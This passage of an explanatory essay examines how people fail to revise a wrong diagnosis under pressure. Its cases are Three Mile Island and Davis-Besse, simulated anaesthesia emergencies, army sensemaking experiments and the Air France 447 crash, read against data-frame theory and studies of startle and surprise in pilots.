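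These differences made the crew's mistake at Davis-Besse much less dangerous, but they do less to explain why Derivan found the leak. The crew at Three Mile Island also had time to find it, because the top of the core stayed under water for about two hours. Closing the block valve and restoring the injection after twenty minutes would probably have saved the reactor. However, Derivan may have had fewer distractions at low power, and one crew at each plant is too few to separate skill from luck.

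Engineers at Babcock & Wilcox had weeks to study what had happened at Davis-Besse. On 1 November 1977 one of them, Kelly, wrote a memo noting that an operator had stopped the injection without regard to the pressure, and suggested new guidelines. A colleague, Walters, replied nine days later that the operators had responded correctly, given their training. Walters also assumed that pressure and level would move in the same direction during a leak, although they had moved in opposite directions at Davis-Besse.

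An engineer with no alarms ringing made the same mistake as the operators, so time pressure cannot fully explain it. The President's Commission found that both the manufacturer and the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission had disregarded warnings that operators needed clearer instructions.

### Fixation errors

A fixation error is a failure to revise a diagnosis despite contrary signs. *Behind Human Error*, a 1994 report by David Woods and colleagues, notes that the original diagnosis usually fits what people know at the time. It becomes a fixation only if they keep it despite contrary signs that they could have noticed and understood.

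This makes Three Mile Island a mixed case. The operators could hardly have interpreted the pressuriser level correctly, because nobody had taught them that it could rise during a leak. But they knew enough to recognise what a hot pipe and a flooded building might mean, so the term fits their response to those signs better.

Véronique De Keyser and Woods described three patterns of fixation in 1990:

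- In "everything but that", people consider many explanations but never the correct one. They jump from one action to another, and their behaviour looks incoherent.
- In "this and nothing else", they stick to one goal or strategy. They may repeat an action or recheck the same gauge several times, even when they can see that it is not helping.
- In "everything is O.K.", they fail to react to signs of trouble, or find a harmless reason for each one.

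The operators' attention to the pressuriser level resembles the "this and nothing else" pattern, and their explanations for the hot pipe resemble "everything is O.K." A crew can evidently show more than one pattern in the same emergency.

Fixation is especially likely in what Johnson and colleagues (1988) call a garden-path problem, where strong early signs point to a plausible but wrong answer and weaker signs of the right answer come later. At Three Mile Island, the familiar feedwater fault, the unlit valve light and the high pressuriser level all appeared in the first five minutes. The evidence for a leak was more scattered and arrived more slowly.

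Operators should not reconsider everything whenever a reading looks odd, because instruments do fail and false alarms are common in many control rooms. Someone who chases every discrepancy may never form a coherent picture, so data-frame theory treats explaining discrepancies away as a normal part of making sense of events. *Behind Human Error* says that researchers had hardly studied how people balance the risk of chasing too many discrepancies against the risk of holding on to a wrong diagnosis. Hindsight bias makes that balance harder to judge afterwards.

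### Who corrects a mistaken diagnosis

In 1984, Woods published an analysis of 99 simulated emergencies with 23 experienced nuclear crews, along with several real events. Crews often noticed when they had carried out an action wrongly, but when they had misdiagnosed the state of the plant, someone else had to correct them. *Behind Human Error* makes the slightly more cautious claim that it usually takes a person with a fresh point of view to break a fixation.

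Mehler came with a fresh mind. He had not spent two hours explaining the readings one by one, and he had no earlier decision to defend. But far more evidence of a leak had also built up by the time he arrived. The night crew might have reached a different diagnosis too if they had seen all of it for the first time at 6 a.m.

Other newcomers did not solve the problem. George Kunder, a technical superintendent, reached the plant less than an hour after the accident began. He recognised that the situation was strange, and told investigators that he had never seen such a high level together with such a low pressure, but he did not find the open valve. Derivan, who did find an open valve, belonged to the crew that had made the original mistake. A fresh observer makes a correction more likely, but does not guarantee one and is not always necessary.

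*Behind Human Error* describes several ways to bring in another view before the next shift arrives. A team can add someone with a different background, ask some members to assess the situation separately, or appoint a person to criticise the group's diagnosis. Working separately seems especially useful, because a newcomer who starts by asking the crew what is wrong may adopt its explanation. Better displays can also help if they show the crew whether its actions are having the intended effect.

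### Plan continuation

People can also hold on to a plan after conditions have changed, which researchers call plan continuation. It differs from fixation because a person may understand the new conditions and still carry on. At Davis-Besse, for example, the operators corrected their diagnosis but hesitated to abandon the action they had based on the old one.

Much of the research concerns airline pilots. On 1 June 1999, American Airlines flight 1420 approached Little Rock, Arkansas, as a thunderstorm reached the airport. The pilots knew about the storm and discussed whether the crosswind was within limits, but they continued the approach. The aircraft ran off the end of the runway and 11 people died.

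Judith Orasanu and colleagues studied the decision errors in 37 US airline accidents from 1978 to 1990 that federal investigators had already reviewed. In most of these errors, the crew kept to the original plan despite signs that they should change it. Key Dismukes, Benjamin Berman and Loukia Loukopoulos later examined 19 US accidents from 1991 to 2000 that investigators had attributed mainly to crew error, and found the same pattern in nearly half of them.

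The two figures measure different things, since Orasanu's group counted errors and Dismukes's group counted accidents. Neither shows how dangerous it is to continue, because many crews continue in doubtful weather, land safely, and do not appear in accident files. To estimate the risk, researchers would need to know how often crews continue and how often they turn away in similar conditions.

Researchers have proposed several reasons why crews carry on. Conditions often worsen gradually, so there is no obvious moment to stop. Pilots who have landed in similar weather before may underestimate the danger. Turning away uses fuel and time, and disappoints passengers and the airline. A crew close to landing is also busy, and finishing a prepared approach takes less effort than working out a new plan. These reasons are plausible, but investigators usually have to infer them from recordings and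 interviews afterward, so it is hard to tell how much each one matters.

Persistence is sometimes sensible, especially if the alternative is irreversible. After an explosion aboard Apollo 13 in 1970, the flight director Glynn Lunney repeatedly questioned his team before he agreed to close a valve to one of the spacecraft's fuel cells. He had good reason to make sure, because he believed that closing the valve would permanently shut off much of the power supply. *Behind Human Error* uses this case to show the conflict between acting early and waiting for more information. The operators at Three Mile Island, by contrast, could have reopened their block valve after closing it.

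### Operators or training

The investigations after Three Mile Island agreed on much of what the operators had done but disagreed about how to describe it. The President's Commission called inappropriate operator action the major factor that turned an incident into a serious accident. It also listed poor training, unclear procedures, the design of the control room and the failure to learn from earlier incidents. It concluded that, given all these weaknesses, an accident like this was "eventually inevitable".

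Malone, Kirkpatrick and colleagues (1980) had a different emphasis in *Human Factors Evaluation of Control Room Design and Operator Performance*. They worked for a company the nuclear regulator had hired to study the accident. They built a full-scale model of the control panels from 280 photographs and had the crew walk through the first 150 minutes of the accident.

A short operator standing at the front panels could not see 503 of the 1,900 displays on the vertical panels behind them. Operators had made 800 changes to the labels on their equipment. Trainees spent only 5% of their time on simulators, although the training programme fully met government standards. The emergency procedures gave little help in diagnosing a failed relief valve or deciding when to override the injection. In 1994 the NRC published a simulator study of how much diagnosis crews still have to do when they have detailed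 procedures.

Malone and colleagues concluded that the errors resulted from the equipment, information, procedures and training and were "not due to operator deficiencies". They said they fully agreed with the President's Commission, but the two reports assign responsibility slightly differently. Malone's team asked what had led to the operators' actions, which were the commission's starting point.

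Derivan defends the operators more strongly. He says that Babcock & Wilcox failed certification exam candidates who did not control the injection as it taught, and that it had never correctly analysed a leak from the top of the pressuriser. About a dozen operators at two plants decided to cut the injection, and all thought it was right. *Perspectives on Human Error* quotes James Reason, who similarly called operators the "inheritors of system defects".

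The agreement among a dozen operators is strong evidence that most people with the same training would have made the first mistake, in which case replacing the individuals would not have prevented it. Derivan has a personal stake in this argument because he was one of the operators, but the Walters memo supports him. His further claim that the investigators understood the real cause and chose not to name it is speculation about their motives.

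His crew had learned the same rule and made the same mistake, but found the leak in about twenty minutes. So the training explains why the operators at Three Mile Island cut the injection, but it doesn't explain nearly as well why they overlooked an open valve for two more hours. The misleading light, the poor displays and the second fault may account for some of that delay. Differences between the people on shift may too, but no investigator could test this by putting another crew in the same control room that morning.

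## Anaesthetists with an unexplained emergency: how an explanation is questioned and replaced

In a simulator, researchers can compare different people in the same emergency, which was impossible at Three Mile Island. Rudolph (2003) studied trainee anaesthetists this way in her doctoral thesis, *Into the big muddy and out again*. Morrison, Rudolph and Carroll (2008) report in *The Dynamics of Diagnosing* that only 9 of the 39 doctors diagnosed the problem correctly.

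### One patient, 39 doctors

The trainees worked in a fully equipped and staffed operating theatre. Each took over the care of a computer-controlled mannequin representing a 29-year-old woman who urgently needed her appendix out. Soon the ventilator had difficulty pushing air into her lungs, her breathing sounded distant, and her blood oxygen began to fall.

Mucus had partly blocked the patient's breathing tube, letting through too little air to keep her alive. Morrison, Rudolph and Carroll, in *Doing System Dynamics Collaboratively w/Social Scientists*, list several other possible causes, including a collapsed lung, an allergic reaction, a faulty ventilator and bronchospasm (a tightening of the airways, as in an asthma attack). Every explanation except the mucus conflicted with some of the evidence, and treating the wrong cause brought no lasting improvement.

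Anaesthetists learn about blocked tubes in training, so the situation was not entirely novel. But because the signs first suggested other problems, most of the doctors had to work out the cause instead of recognising it.

By the twelfth minute one of them, Dr Plummer, was treating bronchospasm, which fitted the patient's history of asthma. Plummer had already sprayed an inhaler down the tube four times, and now ordered adrenaline. The patient's heart rate rose from 93 to 169, but her oxygen saturation fell from 89% to 88%, and a colleague could hear no breath sounds. Plummer told the surgeon that the patient was "just starting to turn the corner".

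Plummer had also checked the tube's depth and was happy with it. The depth suggested that the tube was in the right place, but not that it was unblocked.

### Four ways of handling the problem

Rudolph recorded what the doctors said about their diagnoses, treatments and tests, and went through the video with them afterwards. She found four patterns. Two doctors stalled, meaning they could hardly think of an explanation and did very little. Eleven fixated on a plausible but wrong diagnosis, and often repeated the same step of its treatment. Seventeen jumped from one diagnosis to another without testing any properly, which Rudolph called diagnostic vagabonding. The remaining nine, whom she called adaptive, worked through several steps for a diagnosis, ruled some diagnoses out and found the right one.

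| Pattern | Doctors | Fixed the breathing problem | Different treatment steps for a diagnosis (average) | Times they considered their favourite diagnosis (average) | Diagnoses considered (average) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stalled | 2 (5%) | 0 | 1.0 | 3.0 | 1.5 |
| Fixated | 11 (28%) | 0 | 2.0 | 10.0 | 3.8 |
| Vagabonding | 17 (44%) | 0 | 1.5 | 5.4 | 6.1 |
| Adaptive | 9 (23%) | 7 | 3.6 | 5.9 | 5.0 |

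The adaptive doctors considered slightly fewer diagnoses than the vagabonding ones but took more than twice as many steps to treat or test them. These steps matter because anaesthetists follow standard sequences that combine treatment with diagnosis. For example, if a doctor can pass something down the breathing tube, the tube is not blocked.

These figures don't prove that thorough testing led the doctors to the right answer. Someone who has already found the right diagnosis gets encouraging results, which give them a reason to go on to the next step. The adaptive group also consists of the nine doctors who diagnosed the problem correctly, so it is unclear how much the label describes their method rather than their result. Rudolph worked out the patterns while revising an earlier theory, and they still need to be tested on a new group of doctors.

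Rudolph concluded that the failures came from limits in reflection, communication and metacognition (thinking about one's own thinking), not from weak technical knowledge. That is plausible because all the doctors had studied the problem. But they were trainees, and Morrison and colleagues acknowledge that more knowledgeable doctors might have seen the answer more easily.

### How people build and change a frame

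Data-frame theory is Klein and colleagues' account of how people question and replace an explanation. It came out of a three-year project for the US Army, described in *FOCUS* (Sieck, Klein and colleagues, 2007). A frame is a person's current explanation of what is going on, and it also determines what counts as evidence. It may be a story, a map, a script or a plan.

The process usually starts with one or two striking cues, called anchors, which bring a frame to mind. For Plummer, these may have been the resistance to the ventilator and the history of asthma. The frame then directs the search for more data. A doctor who suspects bronchospasm will listen to the chest and try drugs that open the airways, but has no particular reason to look inside the tube.

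Sooner or later, the doctor may notice an anomaly, something the frame did not lead her to expect. Here, the patient has had an inhaler and adrenaline but is no better. The theory describes six things she might do, in no fixed order:

- She elaborates the frame by adding detail. She listens to both lungs and decides that this is a severe attack.
- She preserves it by explaining the anomaly away. The drugs, she thinks, need more time.
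- She questions it. She asks why drugs that should have helped have done nothing.
- She compares it with another frame. If the trouble is in the lungs, a thin suction tube should slide easily down the breathing tube, but if mucus is blocking the way, it should stick.
- She seeks a new frame, because none of the ones she has tried makes sense of what she sees.
- She reframes. The blocked tube replaces bronchospasm as her explanation, and older evidence changes its meaning. The monitor had shown some carbon dioxide coming back from the lungs, which seemed to show that the tube was working. Now it shows only that the blockage is partial.

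Preserving a frame can lead to fixation errors like those at Three Mile Island. But drugs do take time to work, and waiting may feel much the same to a doctor whether or not it is the right decision.

The theory explains more than the recognition-primed decision does about how people act without a stored pattern. Sieck and colleagues argue that even experts rarely have a complete mental model of a complex system, and that they build an explanation when they need one from fragments such as local links between cause and effect, rules of thumb and familiar groups of cues. Someone who knew the fragments could therefore explain an event she had never encountered. The theory explains little about why the right fragments come to mind for one person and not for another.

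### Tests with army officers

Sieck and colleagues studied information operations officers, whose job is to influence how people in foreign countries make decisions. In the project's first year, six experts and six novices read 11 to 17 short reports based on real events in Bosnia and said what they thought was happening. In one scenario, a sewage problem in a refugee camp led to cholera, which spread when people moved to another camp. The researchers had mixed in irrelevant messages.

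The experts made more connections between the reports, but both groups reasoned in much the same way. When the researchers recoded the transcripts of 11 officers in the third year, they again found little difference. Questioning made up 32% of the experts' attempts to understand the situation and 37% of the novices', so experts apparently don't spend more of their effort doubting themselves.

However, they may ask better questions. In *Basic Questioning Strategies for Making Sense of a Surprise*, Sieck, Peluso and colleagues (2004) gave 60 people a one-page account of a problem in Kosovo. American forces had been using armoured vehicles to escort a bus that took Serb students from their enclave to college. To save money, they withdrew the vehicles in stages, after a campaign to persuade the students that the bus would still be safe. Daily passenger numbers fell from between 60 and 80 to 10.

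The students' mothers decided whether their children would ride, but the forces had assumed that the students decided for themselves. The researchers looked for two questions that could reveal this: why the students had stopped riding, and whether someone else was influencing them.

| Group | People | Asked why the students stopped | Asked who was deciding |
|---|---|---|---|
| No military background | 20 | 10% | 5% |
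| Trained, no field experience | 23 | 4% | 9% |
| Field experience | 13 | 23% | 23% |
| Experts chosen by their peers | 4 | 50% | 50% |

People with field experience, including the four experts, were about four times as likely as everyone else to ask each question, but the numbers are very small (5 of 17, against 3 of the other 43). Classroom training made no clear difference. Most of the experienced officers asked neither question. Only three participants suggested that the family might be deciding, and those with field experience were no more likely to do so. The experiment therefore shows that experience can help people question a frame, but not that it helps them find a better one. In real life, the point of the question would have been to get an answer from the students, but the participants could not ask them.

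The same 60 people also read about an Afghan governor who had met with enemies of the United States. Of those with field experience, 77% questioned the evidence against him, compared with 45% of those with no military background. Hardly anyone in any group thought of the correct explanation, that he was trying to improve relations between factions.

The real officer behind this scenario took about two months to reach that explanation in 2002. At first he thought the governor did not realise how the meetings looked, though most of his colleagues thought the governor was hostile. In August a junior officer from another unit asked the governor, who indicated that he would go on meeting everyone with a stake in the region. The answer had little influence because a junior officer had obtained it. Later that month the first officer and a senior leader met the governor, and the senior leader believed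 him. The first officer fully changed his mind only after that. He had needed evidence from someone he trusted, and data-frame theory, which concentrates on an individual's thinking, barely addresses that need.

Pontis and Blandford (2015), in *Understanding "Influence"*, tested the theory on a task that involved understanding the structure of a community rather than piecing together a chain of events. They asked 11 researchers in human–computer interaction to think aloud while identifying the leaders and rising stars in their own field and in chemistry. Pontis and Blandford used the theory to analyse what people did, but proposed extending it to fit this kind of task. They also noted that Klein and colleagues gave no reason for their claim that people can compare at most three frames at once. The study suggests that the theory's categories are useful outside the military, but it is a weak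 test because researchers who sort behaviour into a theory's categories will usually find some behaviour to put in each. The study also did not involve an emergency, so no lives depended on how quickly the participants worked.

### Committing to an explanation or keeping an open mind

Morrison and colleagues argue that keeping an open mind, which is often recommended to avoid fixation, can also go wrong. A doctor has to act to get new evidence, and she needs some confidence in a diagnosis to act on it for long enough. If she gives up a diagnosis too soon, she will reject even the right one.

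They built a computer model to show how this could happen. A simulated doctor has a leading diagnosis with a plausibility, *p*, between 0 and 1. The more plausible she finds it, the less attention she pays to new evidence:

weight on new evidence = (1 − *p*)^*s*

*s* is the strength of the bias. When *p* is 0.9, new evidence gets a weight of only 0.1 if *s* is 1, but about 0.71 if *s* is 0.15. Meanwhile, an alternative diagnosis gradually gains plausibility, and replaces the first one if it catches up.

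In the main simulations, the first three diagnoses were wrong and the fourth was right. With *s* at 1, the simulated doctor never gave up the first diagnosis. With *s* at 0.15, she reached the right one but dropped it before enough supporting evidence had come in, and moved on to a fifth. With an intermediate value, she rejected the three wrong diagnoses and kept the right one, so some bias in favour of her current explanation helped.

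Taking steps faster could also help a doctor with a weak bias, because the supporting evidence arrived before she moved on to another explanation. Morrison and colleagues warn that training people to avoid fixation may make them more likely to vagabond, or move from one explanation to the next too soon. They expect this risk to be greatest when a problem is new and urgent, information comes slowly, and many explanations seem plausible.

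The model shows that this mechanism could produce what the doctors did, but not that it did. The researchers chose the settings to reproduce patterns they had already seen, and found that other settings could produce them too. For example, a simulated doctor will also fixate if she is slow to think of alternatives. The researchers write that there is "fundamentally too little data" to choose between the models.

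Research on confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence that supports what one already believes, gives a reason to be wary of committing early to an explanation. Morrison and colleagues cite 2001 experiments by Eva Jonas and colleagues, in which people who had made a preliminary decision preferred information that supported it. The preference was stronger when the information came one piece at a time, as it does in most emergencies. So a person who commits early and plans to test the idea may not test it fairly. Eleven of Rudolph's doctors kept returning to a wrong diagnosis, on average ten times.

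The army experiments do not settle whether experienced people keep a more open mind. Experienced officers considered more explanations of the governor's behaviour than trained novices did (1.4 on average, against 0.8), and were more likely than laypeople to say they should suspend judgment. But they were also more confident than laypeople that they understood the situation, although very few of them understood it.

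Sieck and colleagues also describe a 1993 experiment in which the psychologist Kevin Dunbar asked people to work out how certain genes control others. He started them with a wrong hypothesis. Those who kept looking for evidence to support it never found the answer, while those who tried to explain the results that did not fit usually did. In a later study of working biologists, Dunbar found that the most experienced sometimes made the opposite mistake of throwing out good data that supported their hypothesis.

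A doctor can work through all the steps for bronchospasm without committing to that diagnosis, if she decides beforehand what result would make her give it up. The adaptive doctors' behaviour is consistent with this approach, though nobody recorded whether they made such decisions in advance. The approach also depends on tests being quick and safe. Morrison and colleagues point out that a fire commander may have to test an explanation by sending people into a building that could collapse. An anaesthetist can check a tube in seconds, and so has less reason to settle for one explanation at a time. More than half of the doctors Rudolph studied compared several diagnoses at once.

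### Criticising a first impression

Marvin Cohen, Jared Freeman and Steve Wolf proposed another account, the recognition/metacognition model, in *Meta-recognition in Time-Stressed Decision Making* (1996). In this model, a person first recognises a situation in the usual way, then quickly decides whether the first impression deserves a closer look. She considers how much time there is, how serious a mistake would be, and how unfamiliar or uncertain the situation seems. If a closer look isn't worth it, she acts.

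An anaesthetist who questions her explanation looks for three kinds of weakness in it: missing evidence, conflicting evidence, and assumptions that may be unreliable. She then tries to repair these weaknesses by collecting more information, remembering something relevant, or changing an assumption. She stops when the explanation is good enough or time runs out.

Plummer's diagnosis had all three weaknesses. Evidence about the inside of the tube was missing. The lack of improvement conflicted with the diagnosis. And anyone who thought the tube was clear because it was at the correct depth was making a doubtful assumption. A minute spent questioning the diagnosis could have revealed these weaknesses, and the surgeon had already stopped operating.

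In both theories, people can question an explanation and repair or replace it. In data-frame theory, an anomaly usually prompts the questioning. In the recognition/metacognition model, a person can also start questioning because the stakes are high and she has a little time, even if everything seems to fit. That could matter in a garden-path problem like the one at Three Mile Island. Rudolph's conclusion about metacognition favours Cohen and colleagues' approach, but she did not set out to compare the two theories.

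### Results that would count against each theory

Data-frame theory is hard to disprove as a list of activities, because almost anything a person does with an explanation fits one of them. Its claim about anchors is easier to test. Researchers could give two groups of doctors the same facts in a different order. One group would hear first about the asthma, and the other about the secretions filling the tube. If both groups then looked for the same evidence and interpreted it the same way, the first cues would matter much less than they should if the theory is right.

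According to Morrison and colleagues' model, if doctors who tend to vagabond got their test results sooner, more of them should hold on to the right diagnosis. If they still dropped it just as often, impatience with slow evidence would not be the reason.

To test the recognition/metacognition model, researchers could teach one group of doctors to criticise their diagnoses and give another group the same amount of ordinary practice. The results would count against the model if the first group did no better on misleading cases when they had time to think, or if they lost time on simple cases because they could not tell when to stop criticising. They might also find fault with every diagnosis and treat none of them. The training would then have replaced one of Rudolph's patterns with another.

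## Air France 447: what startle and surprise do to trained pilots

On 1 June 2009, the pilots of Air France flight 447 had less than one minute between the first clear sign of trouble and a stall, whereas the anaesthetists had several minutes to question their explanations. The Airbus A330, flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris, hit the Atlantic 4 minutes 23 seconds after the autopilot disconnected, killing all 228 people on board.

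An aircraft stalls when its angle of attack, the angle at which its wings meet the air, becomes too steep and the wings lose much of their lift. Pilots learn in their first hours of training to recover by lowering the nose, but the pilot flying Air France 447 mostly raised it.

The French air accident investigation bureau (BEA) recovered the flight recorders from wreckage 3,900 metres underwater almost two years after the crash. Its *Final Report on the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012) uses the recorders' data to reconstruct the flight.

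### Four minutes and 23 seconds

The captain had left the cockpit to rest about eight minutes earlier, as the aircraft was entering a band of storms near the equator. He left two co-pilots in charge, without specific instructions for crossing the storms. The pilot flying was 32 and had about 2,900 flying hours. He had been worried about turbulence and wanted to climb, but the air was too warm for the aircraft to go much higher. The monitoring pilot was 37 and had about 6,500 hours.

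Ice crystals then probably blocked the pitot probes, the tubes that measure air pressure so that computers can calculate airspeed. The speed on the left-hand display fell from about 275 knots to 60, although the aircraft had not slowed down. The autopilot disconnected with a loud warning, and then the automatic thrust control disconnected too. The flight controls switched to a mode called alternate law, in which the computers no longer prevented a stall.

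The aircraft rolled to the right. The pilot flying took the controls, pushed his sidestick almost fully from side to side and pulled it back. Within ten seconds the nose was 11 degrees above the horizon, compared with about 2.5 degrees in cruise. The aircraft climbed at up to 7,000 feet a minute and lost speed.

A stall warning sounded briefly. "What is that?" the monitoring pilot asked. Eleven seconds after the autopilot disconnected, he said, "we've lost the speeds".

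He was right, and a procedure existed for this failure. The crew should have turned off the remaining automatic guidance and set the nose angle and thrust to values from a table, which would keep the aircraft safe without a speed reading. Neither pilot called for it. The monitoring pilot read out messages from a screen listing the failed systems, but no message showed that conflicting airspeeds were the cause. He did notice the climb and told his colleague several times to descend. The pilot flying lowered the nose somewhat, but not enough to stop the climb.

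After 46 seconds, the stall warning came on again and sounded continuously for 54 seconds. The aircraft probably began to shake. The pilot flying selected full thrust and kept raising the nose. The aircraft reached about 38,000 feet and started to fall.

The original fault had almost cleared by then. About 15 seconds into the long stall warning, all three speed displays agreed on 185 knots, and they stayed valid until around the time the warning stopped. The crew had correct speeds for roughly 40 seconds but did not use them to recognise the stall.

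The captain came back about a minute and a half after the autopilot disconnected. Someone with a fresh view had corrected the diagnosis at Three Mile Island, but the captain did not identify the stall. The monitoring pilot told him they had "tried everything". The captain had not seen how the trouble began, and by then the aircraft was falling at about 10,000 feet a minute. BEA thought that even a crew who understood the situation might not have been able to recover at that point.

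### A warning that stopped at the wrong time

The long stall warning stopped a few seconds after the captain returned, although the stall was getting worse. The aircraft's computers rejected angle-of-attack readings whenever the measured speed was below 60 knots, and the warning could not sound without them.

When the pilot flying later lowered the nose, the readings became valid and the warning returned. On at least two occasions he then raised the nose again, and the warning stopped. Lowering the nose was the right action, so the warning would have misled a pilot who judged his actions by their results. The recordings cannot show whether he was misled, and by then it was probably too late to save the aircraft even with the right response.

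### What the pilots may have been thinking

Neither co-pilot ever mentioned the stall warning or the shaking. The recorders preserved their words and their movements of the controls, so everything about their reasoning is inference. BEA asked a group of pilots, a doctor and a specialist in cognitive science to help with it, and offered several possible explanations for each action:

| What the pilot flying did | What he may have been thinking or reacting to |
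|---|---|
| Raised the nose sharply at first | The shock of the disconnection, or a false reading that the aircraft had dropped about 300 feet |
| Kept the nose up | He was busy with the roll, or was carrying out his earlier wish to climb |
| Added full thrust with the nose high | He remembered the stall procedure for take-off, or was following guidance bars on his display |
| Cut the thrust and tried to extend the speedbrakes | He thought the aircraft was flying too fast |

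The best-supported explanation is that the pilot feared he was flying too fast, because he said "I have the impression we have speed" before he cut the thrust. His training had also taught him, wrongly for this aircraft, that shaking could mean excessive speed. But he said this 51 seconds after the long stall warning began, so it is weak evidence for what he believed at the start. He had also chosen full thrust earlier, which makes little sense if he thought the aircraft was too fast. BEA concluded that he mixed responses to two opposite problems. He resembles the doctors who moved between diagnoses more than those who fixated on one.

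The pilots may not have registered the stall warning. People under a heavy workload can miss a rare sound, especially if it conflicts with what they see, and another alert had sounded for 34 of the 46 seconds before the long warning. Or the pilots may have heard it and dismissed it. Many pilots believed that this type of aircraft could not stall, which was true only while the normal protections were working.

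### Other crews with the same failure

The BEA compared the accident with seventeen similar losses of airspeed data. Those crews also found the situation hard to analyse and rarely turned to the procedure. Many noticed a stall warning and thought it made no sense. Yet none of the known earlier events had led to a significant departure from the flight path.

Other crews also failed to use the procedure and disbelieved a brief warning, but they were safe, so these reactions alone cannot explain the accident. Unlike those flights, Air France 447 kept climbing, and this led to the accident. BEA found the pilot's first sharp pull fairly easy to understand, but could only list possible reasons why the pilot kept pulling.

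The emergency was only partly new to the crew. All three pilots had practised unreliable airspeed in a simulator during the previous training season, but the co-pilots had never done so at high altitude. In the exercise, the pilots knew what was coming, and the airspeed readings disagreed without a stream of failure messages. They had learned a response, but the emergency did not look like the situation in which they had learned it.

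### Startle and surprise

The BEA blamed a "startle effect" for much of what happened in the first seconds, but it used the term loosely. Psychologists distinguish startle, a fast bodily and emotional reaction to something sudden, intense or threatening, from surprise, a mismatch between what happens and what a person expected. *The Influence of Surprise on Upset Recovery Performance in Airline Pilots* (Landman, Groen and colleagues, 2017) notes that either can occur without the other. A slow, harmless change may surprise a pilot without startling her, and a loud bang may startle her even if she expected it.

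Startle and surprise may also interfere with performance in different ways. The startle reflex, which includes a blink and a flinch, usually begins within a tenth of a second. If the threat continues, stress follows, and heart rate and breathing speed up. The proposed mechanism is that the brain prioritizes the threat, leaving less attention and working memory for anything else. Stress can also make movements less precise.

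On this account, responding to a surprise takes time and effort because the pilot must first work out what is happening. That may require reframing, as it did for the anaesthetists. Startle can make this harder because stress can impair this kind of reasoning.

The Air France pilots were plausibly both startled and surprised at the start of the emergency. The autopilot disconnection warning was abrupt and loud enough to startle, and a calm cruise had ended for no obvious reason. But nobody measured the pilots' heart rates, and BEA inferred startle from the timing and size of their control movements. A pilot unused to flying by hand at high altitude might have made similar movements without being startled.

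### The same emergency with and without warning

Researchers can test part of this explanation in simulators. In *The Effectiveness of Airline Pilot Training for Abnormal Events* (2013), Casner, Geven and Williams tested 18 airline pilots on three abnormal events, presenting each both in the familiar form used in training and unexpectedly. According to Landman and colleagues, when the events surprised the pilots, they had substantial difficulty applying procedures they had learned and took longer to respond. But Casner's team did not report checking whether the unexpected versions had surprised the pilots.

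Landman and colleagues included such a check in their own experiment. Twenty airline pilots, who averaged about 7,000 flying hours, first practised recovering from eight unusual situations, including four stalls. Each then faced the same new stall twice. The simulator produced a strong tailwind that cut the airspeed by 75 knots in five seconds, while trimming the nose upwards without the pilots' knowledge.

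Before one of the two stalls, the researchers told the pilot it would happen at a particular landmark. Before the other, they led him to expect a study of illusions of movement, then, just as the stall began, asked him to rate how sick he felt. Half the pilots had the forewarned stall first. On a scale from 0 to 10, the pilots' average rating of surprise was 1.4 with the warning and 8.4 without it.

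The researchers scored each recovery against four steps based on the US aviation regulator's advice:

| Step | Pilots who met it when forewarned | Pilots who met it when unwarned |
|---|---|---|
| Turned off automatic thrust control first | 11 of 20 | 6 of 20 |
| Started by pitching the nose down | 16 of 20 | 6 of 20 |
| Kept the nose down enough to avoid further warnings | 10 of 20 | 5 of 20 |
| Used the trim to help lower the nose | 9 of 20 | 3 of 20 |

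Fourteen pilots met fewer of the criteria without a warning, and none met more. The average time to the first response rose from 2.0 to 4.1 seconds.

However, no pilot came near a critical safety limit in either condition. All the pilots recovered, and the average loss of height rose only from about 1,500 to 1,700 feet. The experiment shows that surprise made pilots follow the recommended steps less closely, but not that it made them lose control.

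The drop from 16 pilots to 6 was also less serious than it sounds. To count as starting correctly, a pilot had to lower the nose without making a strong rolling or rudder movement within two seconds. One unwarned pilot pushed the nose down as hard as the controls allowed but failed because he levelled the wings at the same time. His mistake was very different from raising the nose for most of a minute.

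Some of the extra two seconds must also come from the sickness rating, which drew the pilots' eyes away from their instruments. Many real emergencies involve distraction, but distraction differs from having the wrong expectation, and the experiment cannot separate their effects.

The conditions were otherwise fairly favourable. The pilots had practised stalls within the previous hour or so, knew they were in no danger, and were not significantly more anxious without a warning. A frightening stall months after the last practice could be much harder to handle. Even the forewarned pilots often missed steps, which suggests that some had not fully learned the procedure. Landman and colleagues accept that more thorough training might have protected the pilots from the effect of surprise.

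### Reaction times after startling events

The unwarned stall was both more startling and more surprising, so it was unclear which reaction did the harm. Chen, Landman and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the two in *Relationships Between Pilots' Startle and Surprise Responses and Information-Processing Performance*. At Delft University of Technology, 26 professional pilots flew eight short scenarios in a simulated light propeller aircraft. Some events were meant to be mainly startling, such as a lightning strike, and others mainly surprising, such as a display going black. A shift of heavy cargo was meant to be both. Two of the scenarios were an ordinary take-off and landing.

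While flying, the pilots heard a number every two and a half seconds and had to click a button once if it was odd and twice if it was even. Their reaction times measured how much attention they had to spare. After each scenario, they rated their startle and surprise on scales from 1 to 5.

Pilots responded 49 milliseconds more slowly for every extra point of startle, after the researchers allowed for differences between scenarios and people. Surprise had no significant effect on response time, and neither reaction was clearly linked to accuracy.

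The analysis compared pilots within the same scenario, and those who felt more surprised were not reliably slower to react than those who felt less surprised. This does not necessarily contradict the idea that surprise was the main cause of pilots' poor performance in the stall experiment. Across the eight scenarios, reactions were slower when the events were more surprising (a correlation of 0.72). But the more surprising events were also more startling, and several required the pilot to fight for control of the aircraft. With only eight scenarios, nobody can tell which of these differences slowed the pilots down.

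The events may also have been too easy to explain. A pilot whose display goes black knows at once what has failed, even if she has never seen it happen. The Air France pilots had the harder task of connecting several messages, a shaking aircraft and a warning they may not have believed.

The difference between the lowest and highest possible startle ratings corresponds to about 0.2 seconds, a tenth of the two-second extra delay in the unwarned stall. This makes it less likely that startle alone caused the delay, although the tasks were different and Chen and colleagues think that real emergencies produce stronger startle than a simulator.

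Startle also seems to pass quickly unless something else keeps the pilot busy. Reaction times soon recovered after the lightning strike, but stayed slow for the full 28 seconds of measurement when pilots had to control a damaged or unbalanced aircraft. This is consistent with the idea that startle contributed to the first sharp movements on Air France 447, while confusion and the work of flying did more to prevent a diagnosis over the next four minutes. The Delft experiment cannot confirm this, because it measured responses to spoken numbers and not the quality of diagnosis or flying.

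### Training pilots to manage startle

The BEA pointed out that pilots usually know roughly which failures to expect in a simulator session, so they can learn the correct movements without learning to cope with the shock of an unexpected failure. European rules now require airlines to address startle and surprise in training, but regulators had little evidence about how to do it.

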